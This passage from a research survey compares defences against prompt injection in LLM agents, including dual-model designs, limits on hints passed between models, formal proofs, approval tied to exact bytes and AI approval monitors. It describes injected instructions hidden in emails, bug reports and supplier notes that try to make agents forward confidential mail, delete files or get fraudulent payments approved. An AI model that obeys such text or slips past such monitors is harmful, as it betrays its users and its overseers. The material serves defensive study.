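Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response will complete it whatever the data contain. Forwarding the three latest emails to a manager is data-independent, even if the agent summarizes them first, because the text and the summary can both stay in variables. A plan fixed in advance suits these tasks. By their count, 77 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-independent, but the share varies greatly. About 44% of the banking tasks depend on the data, and many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

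A task can depend on data without needing a new plan, though. The sequence of calls for answering meeting requests varies with the mail, but a programmer could write down every case beforehand. *Trident* sorts its 45 benchmark tasks by how much they depend on content. In two tasks, the request names every action. In 22, a condition or a choice depends on the content, such as whether a venue has confirmed a booking. In 18, the content determines which actions to take and how many, as with the caterer's email. In the last three, the user says only where to look for instructions. A program with branches could in principle handle the first 24 tasks, but not the other 21.

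In practice, CaMeL did much worse than that. With GPT-4.1, it completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs, although no attack succeeded. In 574 runs, the policy blocked a harmless call because it depended on untrusted data, and in another 377 the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. Strict labels seem to have caused more of the failures than early planning did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CaMeL, because the researchers built the benchmark to test replanning and used policies that CaMeL's designers had written for AgentDojo.

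Replanning helps, but *Trident* still completed only 22% to 41% of the runs under attack, depending on the model, on the 18 tasks in which the content decides the actions. When the user could approve calls that its policy would otherwise refuse, FIDES completed 75% of the runs under attack on the whole benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 64% for *Trident*. But the FIDES planner read free text derived from untrusted data in 90% of its runs, and from then on the user's approval was the only check.

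If the user says "do whatever Julia asks in her last message", no policy can always distinguish Julia's wishes from an attacker's, because the user has asked the agent to obey the message. *Trident* leaves the doubtful calls to the user. Seip and colleagues' agent rejects such a request before starting and asks the user to be more specific. Often a few more words are enough. For example, "Accept the meeting Julia proposes if I'm free" names the action and the condition, so the planner can write the whole plan without reading her email.

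## How much information must pass between the models, and at what risk?

A planner that never reads an email may still need to learn something from it, such as whether it contains a meeting request. Each answer the planner receives also gives the email's sender some influence over the plan. One way to measure the upper limit of that influence is to treat the interface between the two models as a channel and calculate its capacity using information theory.

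### Counting the bits

A channel's capacity depends on how many different messages can come out of it. For a channel that adds no errors, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the capacity as

C = log₂ N

where N is the number of possible outputs and C is in bits. A yes-or-no answer has two possible outputs, so it carries 1 bit. A choice among eight options carries 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. A 100-character message can have any of 95 printable characters in each position. That makes 95¹⁰⁰ possible messages and a capacity of 100 × log₂ 95, or about 657 bits.

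The bits add up as the planner asks more questions. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 combinations, so they carry 10 bits. At that rate, 657 answers could carry as much as the 100-character message. Trident's budget for answers limits this total.

An ordinary English sentence of 100 characters carries far less than 657 bits, because most strings of characters aren't English. But an attacker who controls the quarantined model can send any message the interface permits, so the designer has to plan for the full capacity.

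A fixed filter between the models can reduce what gets through but can't add to it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* cites this rule, the data-processing inequality:

I(W; f(Y)) ≤ I(W; Y)

Here Y is what the quarantined model sends, f(Y) is what remains after the filter, and I is the amount of information each carries about the outside world, W. For example, the shopping agent that Jacob and colleagues built gives each review two scores from 0 to 10. The two scores have 121 possible combinations and carry 6.9 bits, so twenty-one reviews could carry about 145 bits. But the planner sees only the median of each score, and the two medians together carry 6.9 bits.

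### What restricted answers cost

Restricting an answer's type doesn't always limit how much information it can carry. A whole number with no upper limit can encode any amount, and so can a long enough list of small numbers. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for this reason.

The bits add up quickly in their bug-fixing agent. For each suspicious piece of code, the quarantined model sends a file number, a first line, a last line and one of eight descriptions of the code's role. In a repository of 4,096 files with 1,024 lines each, each entry takes 12 + 10 + 10 + 3 = 35 bits. A list of 19 entries could carry more information than a 100-character message.

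The list is still safer than the message, because the planner reads it as places in the code, not as a sentence that might contain instructions. But a single bit can do serious harm if a false "yes" releases a payment. Capacity limits how many different things an attacker can make the planner do, but not how bad each one is. Accepting an untrusted "yes", as Costa and colleagues would allow, therefore seems reasonable only if the user could accept the consequences of either answer.

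Jacob and colleagues measured what restricted answers cost in three agents.

| Agent | Model | Utility, undivided | Utility, divided | Attack success, undivided | Attack success, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The scheduling agent lost nothing because it needs only a list of times, and its interface carries exactly that. The shopping result is less informative because an agent could probably score well without learning much from the reviews. The simulated shop had no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some, and they scored the agent on whether it bought a product that matched the request.

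Bug fixing is the hardest of the three, and the divided agent repaired 42 fewer of the 180 bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the bug reports, which often explain the problem in ordinary language. A category and some line numbers omit most of that explanation.

Costa and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo without any policy checks. The less untrusted data the planner could see, the fewer tasks it completed and the fewer attacks succeeded.

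| What the planner can see | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Hidden values, if it opens them | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| No hidden values | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% | 0 |

### Short hints in free text

A fixed format works when the designer can foresee what the planner will need to know. *Twin Agent*, published in July 2026 by Zhanhao Hu and colleagues, describes a design for tasks where that is difficult. The design allows free text between the models but keeps it very short.

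An Explore Agent reads everything, including the untrusted text, but can't take privileged actions. A Safe Agent has the tools but doesn't read the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint about what to do next, limited to 100 characters for software tasks and 200 for AgentDojo.

The hints can be this short because the Explore Agent also sees what the Safe Agent has done so far. The idea comes from video compression, where the sender saves space by transmitting only what the receiver can't predict from earlier frames. The researchers express the aim as choosing a hint H that minimises

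D(π(T, H, I), π(T, U, I)), subject to length(H) ≤ b

T is the trusted information, U is the untrusted text, I is the record of the Safe Agent's work so far, and b is the length limit. The second π term is the action an undefended agent would take after reading everything, and D measures how far the Safe Agent's action departs from it. Nobody computes this in practice. The researchers instead prompt the Explore Agent to send only useful facts that the Safe Agent lacks.

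Software cuts off or blocks any hint that exceeds the limit. A model then checks each hint for signs of prompt injection, and the Safe Agent's prompt describes hints as untrusted background information. The design assumes that, with current models, an attacker will struggle to write a hint short enough to fit, innocent enough to pass the check and persuasive enough to mislead the Safe Agent. The researchers say they have no formal guarantee of this.

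They tested the design on three sets of tasks, using attacks that weren't adapted to it.

| Tasks | Model | Agent | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Software | GPT-5.2 | Divided, no channel | 0% | 0% |
| Software | GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
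| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Business software | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| Business software | GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Business software | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| Business software | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The software tasks were 232 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a standard test for coding agents. The researchers added text to each bug report telling the agent to create or delete a file. Twin Agent repaired about three more bugs than the undefended agent, a difference too small to mean much. On the business tasks, which involved customer records and finance, two of the 60 attacks still succeeded with each model.

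The agent without a channel scores zero because its acting half never learns anything from the bug report, which is the only description of the bug. It therefore has no indication of what is broken in a large repository. This setup is stricter than Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which lets the privileged model see a choice from a fixed list. The result shows that the task needs some information to cross the interface, but it doesn't show how much.

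With restricted answers, the bug-fixing agent of Jacob and colleagues kept about two thirds of the utility it had without the defense, while Twin Agent kept all of its utility. Both experiments used the same model and bugs from the same collection, but the comparison is only approximate because the agents and the selections of bugs differed.

### The comparison with CaMeL

On AgentDojo, Twin Agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading any data. The comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL because the researchers gave its planner only 3 attempts instead of the default 10 to save computing costs. They report that this reduced its utility from about 35% to 30.9%, so most of the gap would remain with the default setting. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL separately with GPT-4o-mini and got almost the same utility, 30.0%.

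A larger problem is that comparisons of this kind favor agents that never stop for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* points out that tests of CaMeL and FIDES have usually counted a task as failed if it needed a person's approval, while giving undefended agents full credit for actions that nobody had checked. Twin Agent has the same advantage because it has no policy that would stop such actions. Also, CaMeL's 0% comes from rules that the software enforces, whereas Twin Agent's 0.1% was measured against one kind of attack.

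Twin Agent's total rose by one task, but its utility fell sharply on the Slack tasks, where the agent works with a team's chat messages. It dropped from 90.5% to 66.7% there, or from 19 of 21 tasks to 14. Small gains on the other three groups offset this loss.

Costa and colleagues' agent also lost the most utility on Slack tasks when it couldn't see hidden values, which suggests that these tasks depend heavily on the content of messages and web pages. A 200-character hint may not hold enough of that content, which could explain the drop on Slack with Twin Agent. Banking utility fell almost as far in Costa and colleagues' test but rose slightly with Twin Agent. However, the undefended Gemini agent had completed only 7 of the 16 banking tasks, so its score had much less room to fall.

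### Longer hints and adapted attacks

*Twin Agent* also varied the limit on hints from 50 to 200 characters and tried removing it. Longer hints improved utility but made attacks more likely to succeed. This supports the idea that a designer can trade security for utility by changing a single number. The utility curve is rough, though, because it comes from only 20 tasks, so each counts for 5 percentage points. The checker and the warning in the Safe Agent's prompt each reduced successful attacks further, and the two together worked best.

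Twin Agent cost about twice as much per software task as the undefended agent with limits of 50 and 100 characters, because it runs an extra agent.

Attacks adapted to the design succeeded in 11 of the 232 software tasks, or 4.7%. In 57 tasks, at least one malicious hint got past the checker, but the Safe Agent usually compared the hints with the code and found the real bug anyway. The researchers then ran each of the 11 compromised tasks five more times, and no attack succeeded. They concluded that the original failures were largely due to chance. That may be right, but zero successes in 55 runs is compatible with a success rate of about 5% per run, and an attacker can file more than one bug report.

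The limit also applies to each hint, not to the whole task. A Safe Agent that takes 30 steps could receive 3,000 characters, about the length of a fairly long email, with a capacity of about 19,700 bits. No malicious hint succeeded in a test of single steps, so repeated exposure may explain some of the 11 failures, but that test used only 20 hints, too few to be sure. The design could also limit the total length of hints, although the agent might then run out of hints before finishing a long task.

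### When the channel carries a full summary

Some systems separate the models but don't tightly limit what passes between them. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested several defences for systems of AI agents, including one they call "dual-LLM", in which a quarantined model summarizes the result of every tool call and the acting model reads the summary. In Willison's design, the privileged model would have received only a name standing for the summary.

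Under its prompt, the quarantined model should describe any instructions it finds without repeating them, copy only plain facts such as file names and numbers, and warn the acting model about suspicious content. If it follows this prompt, the acting model receives the vendor's hidden line as a remark that the email contains an instruction to forward mail. If the hidden line causes the quarantined model to ignore its prompt, the acting model could receive the instruction itself.

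In this version, isolation means only that the acting model doesn't read the original text, but the text's author can still influence what the acting model does read. The quarantined model must therefore be trusted, even though it reads the hostile text. If we assume that it might send anything, dividing the work between the two models gives no protection.

The summaries also made the agents less useful. On a test in which several agents repaired different bugs in the same repository, the summaries reduced the share of bugs repaired by 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.0). A summary can hold much more than a 100-character hint, but ORBIT's quarantined model sees only the tool call and its result, so it must select details without information about the task, whereas Twin Agent's Explore Agent has information about what the Safe Agent is trying to do. The sender's information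 about the receiver's needs may therefore matter more than how much the sender can send.

Hagag and colleagues did not test this defence against prompt injection. Their attacks came from users with harmful requests, from compromised agents and from agents working together, and summarizing tool results isn't designed to stop any of these.

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested free-text summaries against prompt injection. They took 22,899 hostile emails from a public contest and selected the 649 that had made a single GPT-5 mini agent send an unauthorised email. They divided the agent into a reader, which could not send mail, and an actor, which could send mail but saw only the reader's summaries. Only 2 of the 649 attacks succeeded when the reader wrote its summaries as free text, and none succeeded when it had to put them into labelled fields for the sender,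 subject, content and requested actions.

The labelled fields still contained free text, and an automatic check found signs of injected content in 63.7% of the summaries. The researchers let these summaries through to see what would happen. Hostile text therefore often reached the actor, but in a form too weakened for the actor to obey. This is encouraging, but the attackers had written their emails for a single agent, not for a reader that would summarize them. Cheng and Tsao also didn't measure utility, so an actor that never sent any mail would have scored perfectly.

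Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys, in which the main agent specifies the fields it wants before it calls a tool, and a temporary worker agent reads the result and fills them in. The fields can hold free text. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, AgentSys had a utility of 64.4%, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent, and reduced attack success from 30.7% to 0.78%.

Part of the benefit comes from discarding the worker's memory after each call. An undefended agent keeps hostile text in its prompt and reads it again at every later step. In four-step tasks, attacks on such an agent succeeded 60.5% of the time when the hostile text arrived in the first step, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth.

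AgentSys tests more than the channel, because its workers can also call tools. A separate model must approve any worker's call that could change something. If it refuses, another model removes instructions from the text and the worker tries again. Without these two models, utility was 56.1% and attack success was 2.19%. The division provided most of the security, but the system needed the two extra models to match the undefended agent's utility.

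### Letting the whole text through

Sometimes the planner needs the full text, for instance when an email lists ten things to do. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes Prudentia, a version of FIDES that can ask the user to endorse the email. If the user agrees, the planner reads it as trusted text and can carry out all ten items without asking the user to approve each one. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES did, and it cut the number of times a person had to step in by a factor of up to 1.9.

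Once the user endorses that email, there is no limit on how much information it can pass to the planner, so the user has to judge the same text that the planner will read. If the approval screen displayed the vendor's email as a mail program does, the white text would be invisible, and the user would endorse an order to forward confidential mail without knowing it was there.

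## What can be guaranteed about the actions a split agent takes?

Approving an action and carrying it out are separate steps, and the facts can change in between. Suppose the email assistant finds that its user is free on Tuesday at three and asks for approval to accept a meeting then. If a colleague books the same hour before the user approves, the assistant accepts a meeting that no longer fits. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines this fault, called time-of-check to time-of-use, for AI agents. It occurs when someone changes something after an agent checks it and before the agent acts on it. Memory shared by two processes has the same weakness.

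Few researchers have studied the problem in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on it. In one, three defences combined reduced the share of agent runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

### Approving a result

An action can also do more than the approver expected, even when the call itself looks fine. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples involving an agent that has permission to mark an invoice as paid. Someone may put the vendor on a blocklist after the approval. The database may have a rule that adds an unapproved notification whenever an invoice changes. Or a payment request may go through while the reply gets lost, so an agent that tries again pays twice.

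The EffectMatch system requires the application to list in advance every lasting change that an action may make. Software then runs the action inside a database transaction and records what actually changed. If the two lists match exactly, it makes the changes permanent; otherwise, it cancels them. If it can't confirm that it recorded every change, it doesn't count the action as a success, and later steps don't start automatically. Each approval works only once, and only if the records haven't changed since the approver decided.

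On twelve business tasks, EffectMatch accepted every correct run and rejected all 39 combinations of a task and a planted fault. The researchers wrote the lists of approved changes by hand for these tests, and a real product would need such lists, or rules that generate them, for every kind of action. Cancelling also works only for changes still inside the system. Software can't recall an email that has already been sent, though it can stop the next step.

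### Comparing an agent with an obedient twin

An agent may make only the changes it was supposed to make and still reveal private data to a stranger. Noninterference, the classical standard for preventing this, requires that nothing an attacker observes depends on the user's private data, whatever the attacker sends. The email assistant fails this test when it answers a meeting request, because its reply reveals when the user is free. Designers can add exceptions for permitted disclosures, but they must write them for each task.

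In November 2026, Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey proposed a different standard in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. The standard compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent wouldn't leak. The idea comes from research on Spectre that compared a processor that works ahead of the program with one that runs every instruction in order.

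More precisely, take two possible versions of the user's private data, σ₁ and σ₂. An agent leaks the difference between them if the attacker can send it the same content in both cases and observe different results. Relative security requires, for every such pair, that

the agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ the reference agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂)

The reference agent starts with the same data, but the attacker may send it a different email.

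Suppose a stranger's email orders the assistant to send its user's calendar, and the assistant obeys. The assistant still counts as secure, because the stranger could have learned the same thing by sending the reference agent a genuine meeting request. If the email also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant no longer counts as secure, because no email would make the reference agent send that.

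The standard is lenient in that it depends only on which versions of the data an attacker could tell apart with some email, not on how much one email reveals. Dongol gives the example of a plan that reads a stranger's guess at a secret and answers whether it is right. If an injection made the agent send the whole secret, the agent would still pass, because an attacker could use the reference agent to tell any two secrets apart by guessing one of them. For a four-digit code, that treats an answer worth at most 1 bit the same as a disclosure worth about 13. A stricter version, uniform relative security, fixes the reference agent's input without regard to the secret, and the agent in this example fails it.

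A monitor that refuses every call also passes, so designers still have to measure utility.

### When to withdraw the tools

A fence is a rule that withdraws tools from the agent during a run. Its position determines what it protects. Dongol compares three plans in which the agent has a tool for sending messages and reads both a stranger's email and a secret.

| When the plan withdraws the tool | What a hidden instruction could still send |
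|---|---|
| After reading the email and then the secret | The secret |
| After reading the email, before the secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Before reading the email | Nothing |

In a processor, a barrier can go just before the code that would leak data. A prompt injection, however, supplies the leaking call itself, and the model may make that call at any time after reading the injected text, so the agent's tools have to be restricted before it reads the text. A monitor can do this automatically if the agent must ask it for permission to read, because the monitor can withdraw the tools before delivering, for example, an email.

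Dongol's fence theorem says that a fence at the first untrusted read makes every plan relatively secure, under these conditions:

- The fence covers every tool that an injected instruction could call.
- No trusted input gives any of those tools back later.
- Each injected instruction makes a single call. A longer injected program could overwrite a value that the plan itself sends later.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It can't decide when to obey by looking at private data or at the monitor's refusals.
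- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing.
- The run ends. If it doesn't, the model must not be able to go on obeying injections forever.

The proof matches the two agents step by step. Whenever the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor silently refuses it and the reference agent waits. At every other step, the two agents do the same thing. The argument is the same for every plan, so it also proves the uniform version of the standard.

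Within its conditions, the theorem holds even for a model that treats all text from strangers as instructions. It doesn't depend on an attack success rate, so it is a very different kind of evidence from Anthropic's 1.4%. But the fence suits an assistant that only summarizes mail. An assistant that has to answer a meeting request needs its sending tool after reading the email, and the fence would remove that tool.

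Agents that handle one email after another eventually need their tools back. If the monitor returns them while the model's prompt still contains the last email, an instruction in that email can make the model use them. Returning the tools only at the start of a fresh session, with no text from strangers left in the prompt, prevents this. Dongol also modelled a published 2024 attack on ChatGPT, in which an instruction survived into later conversations because the model had saved it in long-term memory. Treating that memory as untrusted, and so withdrawing the tools whenever it is loaded, restores the guarantee.

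### Approving a tool or an exact call

A user's approval can let the assistant send something after it has read a stranger's email. Dongol shows that exactly what the user approves matters a great deal.

Suppose a user named Alice approves a reply, and the monitor records this as permission for the next use of the sending tool. If the model obeys a hidden instruction to send her private data before the plan sends the reply, that message uses up the permission, and the monitor then blocks the reply she approved. This is a small example of the confused deputy problem, because nothing ties the approval to the purpose Alice had in mind.

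If the monitor instead records the exact text and recipient of each approved reply, an injected call gets through only if it is identical to an approved one. The agent eventually sends every approved reply and sends nothing else. Dongol proved this for all injected sending calls, provided the model doesn't follow injected instructions forever.

This guarantee holds only against an attacker who can't observe timing. If Alice's private data happened to match her reply, the injected call would send that reply one step early, and an attacker who could measure timing precisely enough could learn of the match. For most users this leak would be very small. The larger worry is that Alice may approve a reply without reading it properly, which the theorem doesn't cover.

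### Two models, with and without labels

In the dual-LLM pattern, an injection can corrupt the quarantined model's answer but can't add a tool call. Dongol tests a plan that gives the quarantined model both the user's private notes and a stranger's email, asks it to write a reply, and sends the result to the stranger.

Without labels on the data, this agent leaks, because the quarantined model can quote the private notes in its reply. If the data carries labels like those in CaMeL, the software marks the reply as private, since the model wrote it with access to the notes, and the monitor blocks it. This is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but it blocks honest replies too. Having Alice approve the exact call would let honest replies through, but it takes up her time.

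Labels on data can also miss a leak through the plan's decisions. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan sends the stranger either a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so both pass the check, but a corrupted answer can make the choice depend on the notes, and the stranger then learns 1 bit about them. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values according to the decisions behind them, which should prevent this leak, but Dongol hasn't yet modelled it.

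A designer might avoid the trouble by not giving the quarantined model the notes at all. That works when the reply doesn't need them.

### How far these proofs reach

Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small agents in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The development is about 31,600 lines long. Claude Code helped generate the proofs, but Isabelle checked every one, so it is reasonable to treat the theorems as correct. It is still an open question whether a given product fits them.

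The product would have to satisfy seven assumptions. One is Anderson's old requirement that every tool call and every untrusted read go through the monitor, which an agent with an unmonitored browser does not meet. Another is that attackers cannot see refusals, for instance in an error message. A third is that showing the user a summary does not load an image from an outside address, because that would send a signal to whoever runs the site.

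Even if all seven assumptions hold, the theory covers only leaks. If a stranger's email makes the assistant delete all of its owner's messages, as in Willison's example of Marvin, relative security is not violated, because nothing private has leaked. The theory also excludes systems of several agents, side channels and mistakes by the planner. It does not cover agents whose model chooses every call as it goes either, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. Most coding agents work this way, including the ones that people now leave to run with an AI monitor.

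### Approval tied to exact bytes

Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher, built and tested a monitor for that less orderly kind of agent and reported the results in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (September 2026). The system has the planner, policy gate, executor and auditor described earlier, and it assumes that the agent proposing the actions is hostile. The gate is ordinary software with 17 rules. When it approves a script, it records a hash of the file. The executor recomputes the hash just before execution and runs the script only if the file is unchanged.

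Jing learned from tests that this was necessary. In the first version, the approval covered only the agent's description of what it meant to do, so the agent could change the file afterwards. Two of seven such changes deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven ran. A later version still let an agent use the same approval twice, and it blocked only 77.8% of these and similar attempts. Once Jing made every approval single-use, it blocked all of them. Jing found four defects in total, all through tests rather than design review.

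The benchmark has 313 cases, including harmless tasks, openly dangerous commands, disguised ones, attempts to tamper with approvals, and deliberately triggered failures. The attack success rates below are for 117 disguised commands that could have run.

| Configuration | Attack success | Harmless tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that inspects the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
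| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, with a check of the exact bytes | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The byte check has no effect on disguised commands because it only confirms that the file that runs is the one that was approved. In the 31 tampering cases, it raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The last large drop in the table came from the sandbox, and Jing acknowledges that the division of roles should not be credited with the final 7.7%.

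The sandbox also caused all the false denials, which affected 6 of 54 harmless tasks. The gate allowed work in folders where the sandbox blocked writing, so a task could pass the gate and then fail. Better configuration could probably prevent most of these denials.

The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing reran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. The rates are close only by luck, because the model had predicted that five of the 94 would take effect and none of those was among the five that did. A designer who fixed only the predicted failures would have fixed the wrong ones. One of the real failures deleted a file outside the agent's workspace, because the sandbox blocked such deletions only on the disk volume that held the workspace. The model missed this because it was built on the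 assumption that a sandbox that refuses to write a file would also refuse to delete it.

For comparison, Jing told three language models to require approval before anything dangerous and had each judge a sample of the cases. They let through 90% to 100% of the disguised commands. These figures overstate the models' failures because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, reasoning that an agent might grant its own request. GPT-6 Astra, which let through all the disguised commands by this count, asked for confirmation in about a third of all its decisions. The models' inconsistency is harder to attribute to this scoring rule. Given the same case five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 49% to 71% of cases.

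The auditor needs a complete log to review. At first, about 10% of the entries disappeared when two processes wrote to the log at once, and 31% disappeared with eight processes. A file lock fixed this.

### Keeping writing apart from running

A hash proves that nobody changed a file after its approval, but this check gives no protection if the same agent can both write and approve files. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system for running agents, which separates these powers by barring any party from both writing bytes and running them. Similarly, operating systems let a program write to a page of memory or execute it, but not both at once.

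In the simplest case, an agent edits a file of build instructions and a human approves it. L3M stores a hash of that file and of the scripts it calls, and any later edit to them cancels the approval. Running the file takes no arguments from the model, so the agent can't add anything at that point.

The work can also be split between two agents. A builder writes and compiles a program but has no permission to run it. A runner receives the finished program, can't change it, and can write only to a new, empty folder. If untrusted text takes over the builder, the builder can produce a harmful program, but that program can't do anything until the runner receives it. The separation is imperfect because compiling can itself execute code, so the build needs its own sandbox without network access.

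L3M enforces some of these divisions everywhere. For example, an agent can never grant permissions to itself. Other divisions, such as the one between builder and runner, are optional patterns. L3M allows a user to give one agent both private source code and access to any website.

L3M is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so its theorems are about the checks in the code that runs. One theorem is that a new agent's permissions never exceed those of the agent that created it. Another is that, under the default settings, every call that L3M can't undo and that no permission has limited in advance goes to review. The reviewer is an AI monitor without tools, and it consults a human only if it and the agent still disagree after a short exchange.

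Eisenach and colleagues argue that the separate checks add up to a secure system, but they acknowledge that they have no theorem about a whole session. A hijacked agent can still do anything its permissions allow, and the theorem about review doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will be right.

They measured the cost on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with Claude Opus 5 as the agent throughout.

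| System | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, review off | 41.7% |
| L3M with only actions it can undo or has limited in advance | 27.0% |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that the restricted agent can do about two thirds of what the same system does with a shell. The restricted agent compares less well when individual attempts are counted, with 18 successes against 34. The gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell is probably due more to L3M being new and untuned than to its permissions.

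Reviewing shell commands did not significantly change task success, but it increased model calls by about 85% and tokens by 50%. The tasks were ordinary ones without attackers, so the test did not measure how much harm review prevents.

### What a fully verified kernel covers

seL4, an operating-system kernel whose main job is to keep programs apart, has the strongest guarantee of this kind for a working system. Klein (2009) reported a proof that its C code behaves exactly as specified, assuming that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct. On some processors, later proofs extend to the binary code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. This matters because the compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and is likely to have bugs (Heiser, 2026).

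Further proofs show that, in the configurations they cover, the kernel prevents one program from changing another's data, taking its resources or learning its secrets without authorisation. According to the seL4 project, the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors was finished only in 2026, and nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's approximately 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009.

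Defects have turned up in the parts of seL4 that its proofs don't cover. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, the hardware, and the management of caches (small stores of fast memory). Release notes for version 16.0.0 describe a flaw in cache management that could crash even verified configurations on some Arm processors, because the proof had assumed that this part was correct (seL4). The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover leaks through timing. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) lists verification for multicore processors as still in progress.

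The proofs also depend on how the developer sets up the system. If the developer gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will let them use it. Suppose the two halves of the email assistant ran as separate programs on seL4, and only the privileged half could send mail. The kernel could stop the quarantined half from reaching the mail tool directly. But if the quarantined half returned the attacker's address as Bob's, the kernel would deliver that answer correctly, and the privileged half would send the document to the attacker.

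## How far does the comparison between programs and language models hold?

seL4 can keep two programs apart because the processor checks every access to memory. A language model has no equivalent check inside its prompt, and this is the most serious objection to applying the lessons of older software to AI.

### Instructions and data in one prompt

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a version of this objection in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, warns developers against treating the two attacks alike. In SQL injection, a visitor types part of a database command into a field on a web page, and a careless site pastes it into its own command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database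 never runs the text as a command.

A prompt has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Suppose a recruiter's software instructs a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in a CV ordering the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to ignore orders in it, but these methods only add a distinction on top of a technology that lacks it. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy. Developers can reduce the risk, but if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

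The best models now make the distinction very well, though nothing guarantees that they will. Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) tested AI monitors that approve or block an agent's payments to suppliers, and tried to mislead them with planted notes. Notes written for smaller models never changed a verdict by Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, and changed one by Gemini 4 Argon. DeepSeek-V3.2 then rewrote notes for Opus over 25 rounds, and none of 640 verdicts changed. But half of those tests tried to get a fraud approved and half tried to get a correct payment blocked, and zero successes in 320 tests of each kind is compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.2%. The result also covers only one attacker, whereas a parameterised query protects against any input.

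But an operating system doesn't protect the parts of a single process from each other either, which is why OpenSSH's developers used two processes and Chrome gave each site its own. A prompt is like a single process in this respect. If a developer runs the planner and the quarantined model as separate calls, ordinary software decides which text enters each prompt, and hostile text in one prompt can reach the other only through the interface.

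David C recommends the same approach, with safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the system can do. The article also quotes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, a model reading the vendor's email couldn't search the mailbox for confidential messages, because the vendor isn't allowed to.

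The comparison is weaker on the receiving side of the interface. OpenSSH's monitor process can read a hostile request safely if its code is correct, because that code handles the request as data. A privileged model that reads a hostile sentence may follow it as an instruction, however good the surrounding software is. OpenSSH's developers could make the monitor safer by correcting its code, but the designer of an AI system mostly has to restrict what the privileged model receives.

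### Well-formed messages that mislead

OpenSSH's monitor process can reject a request that has the wrong form or arrives at the wrong time, but checks of this kind cannot identify a misleading English sentence. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

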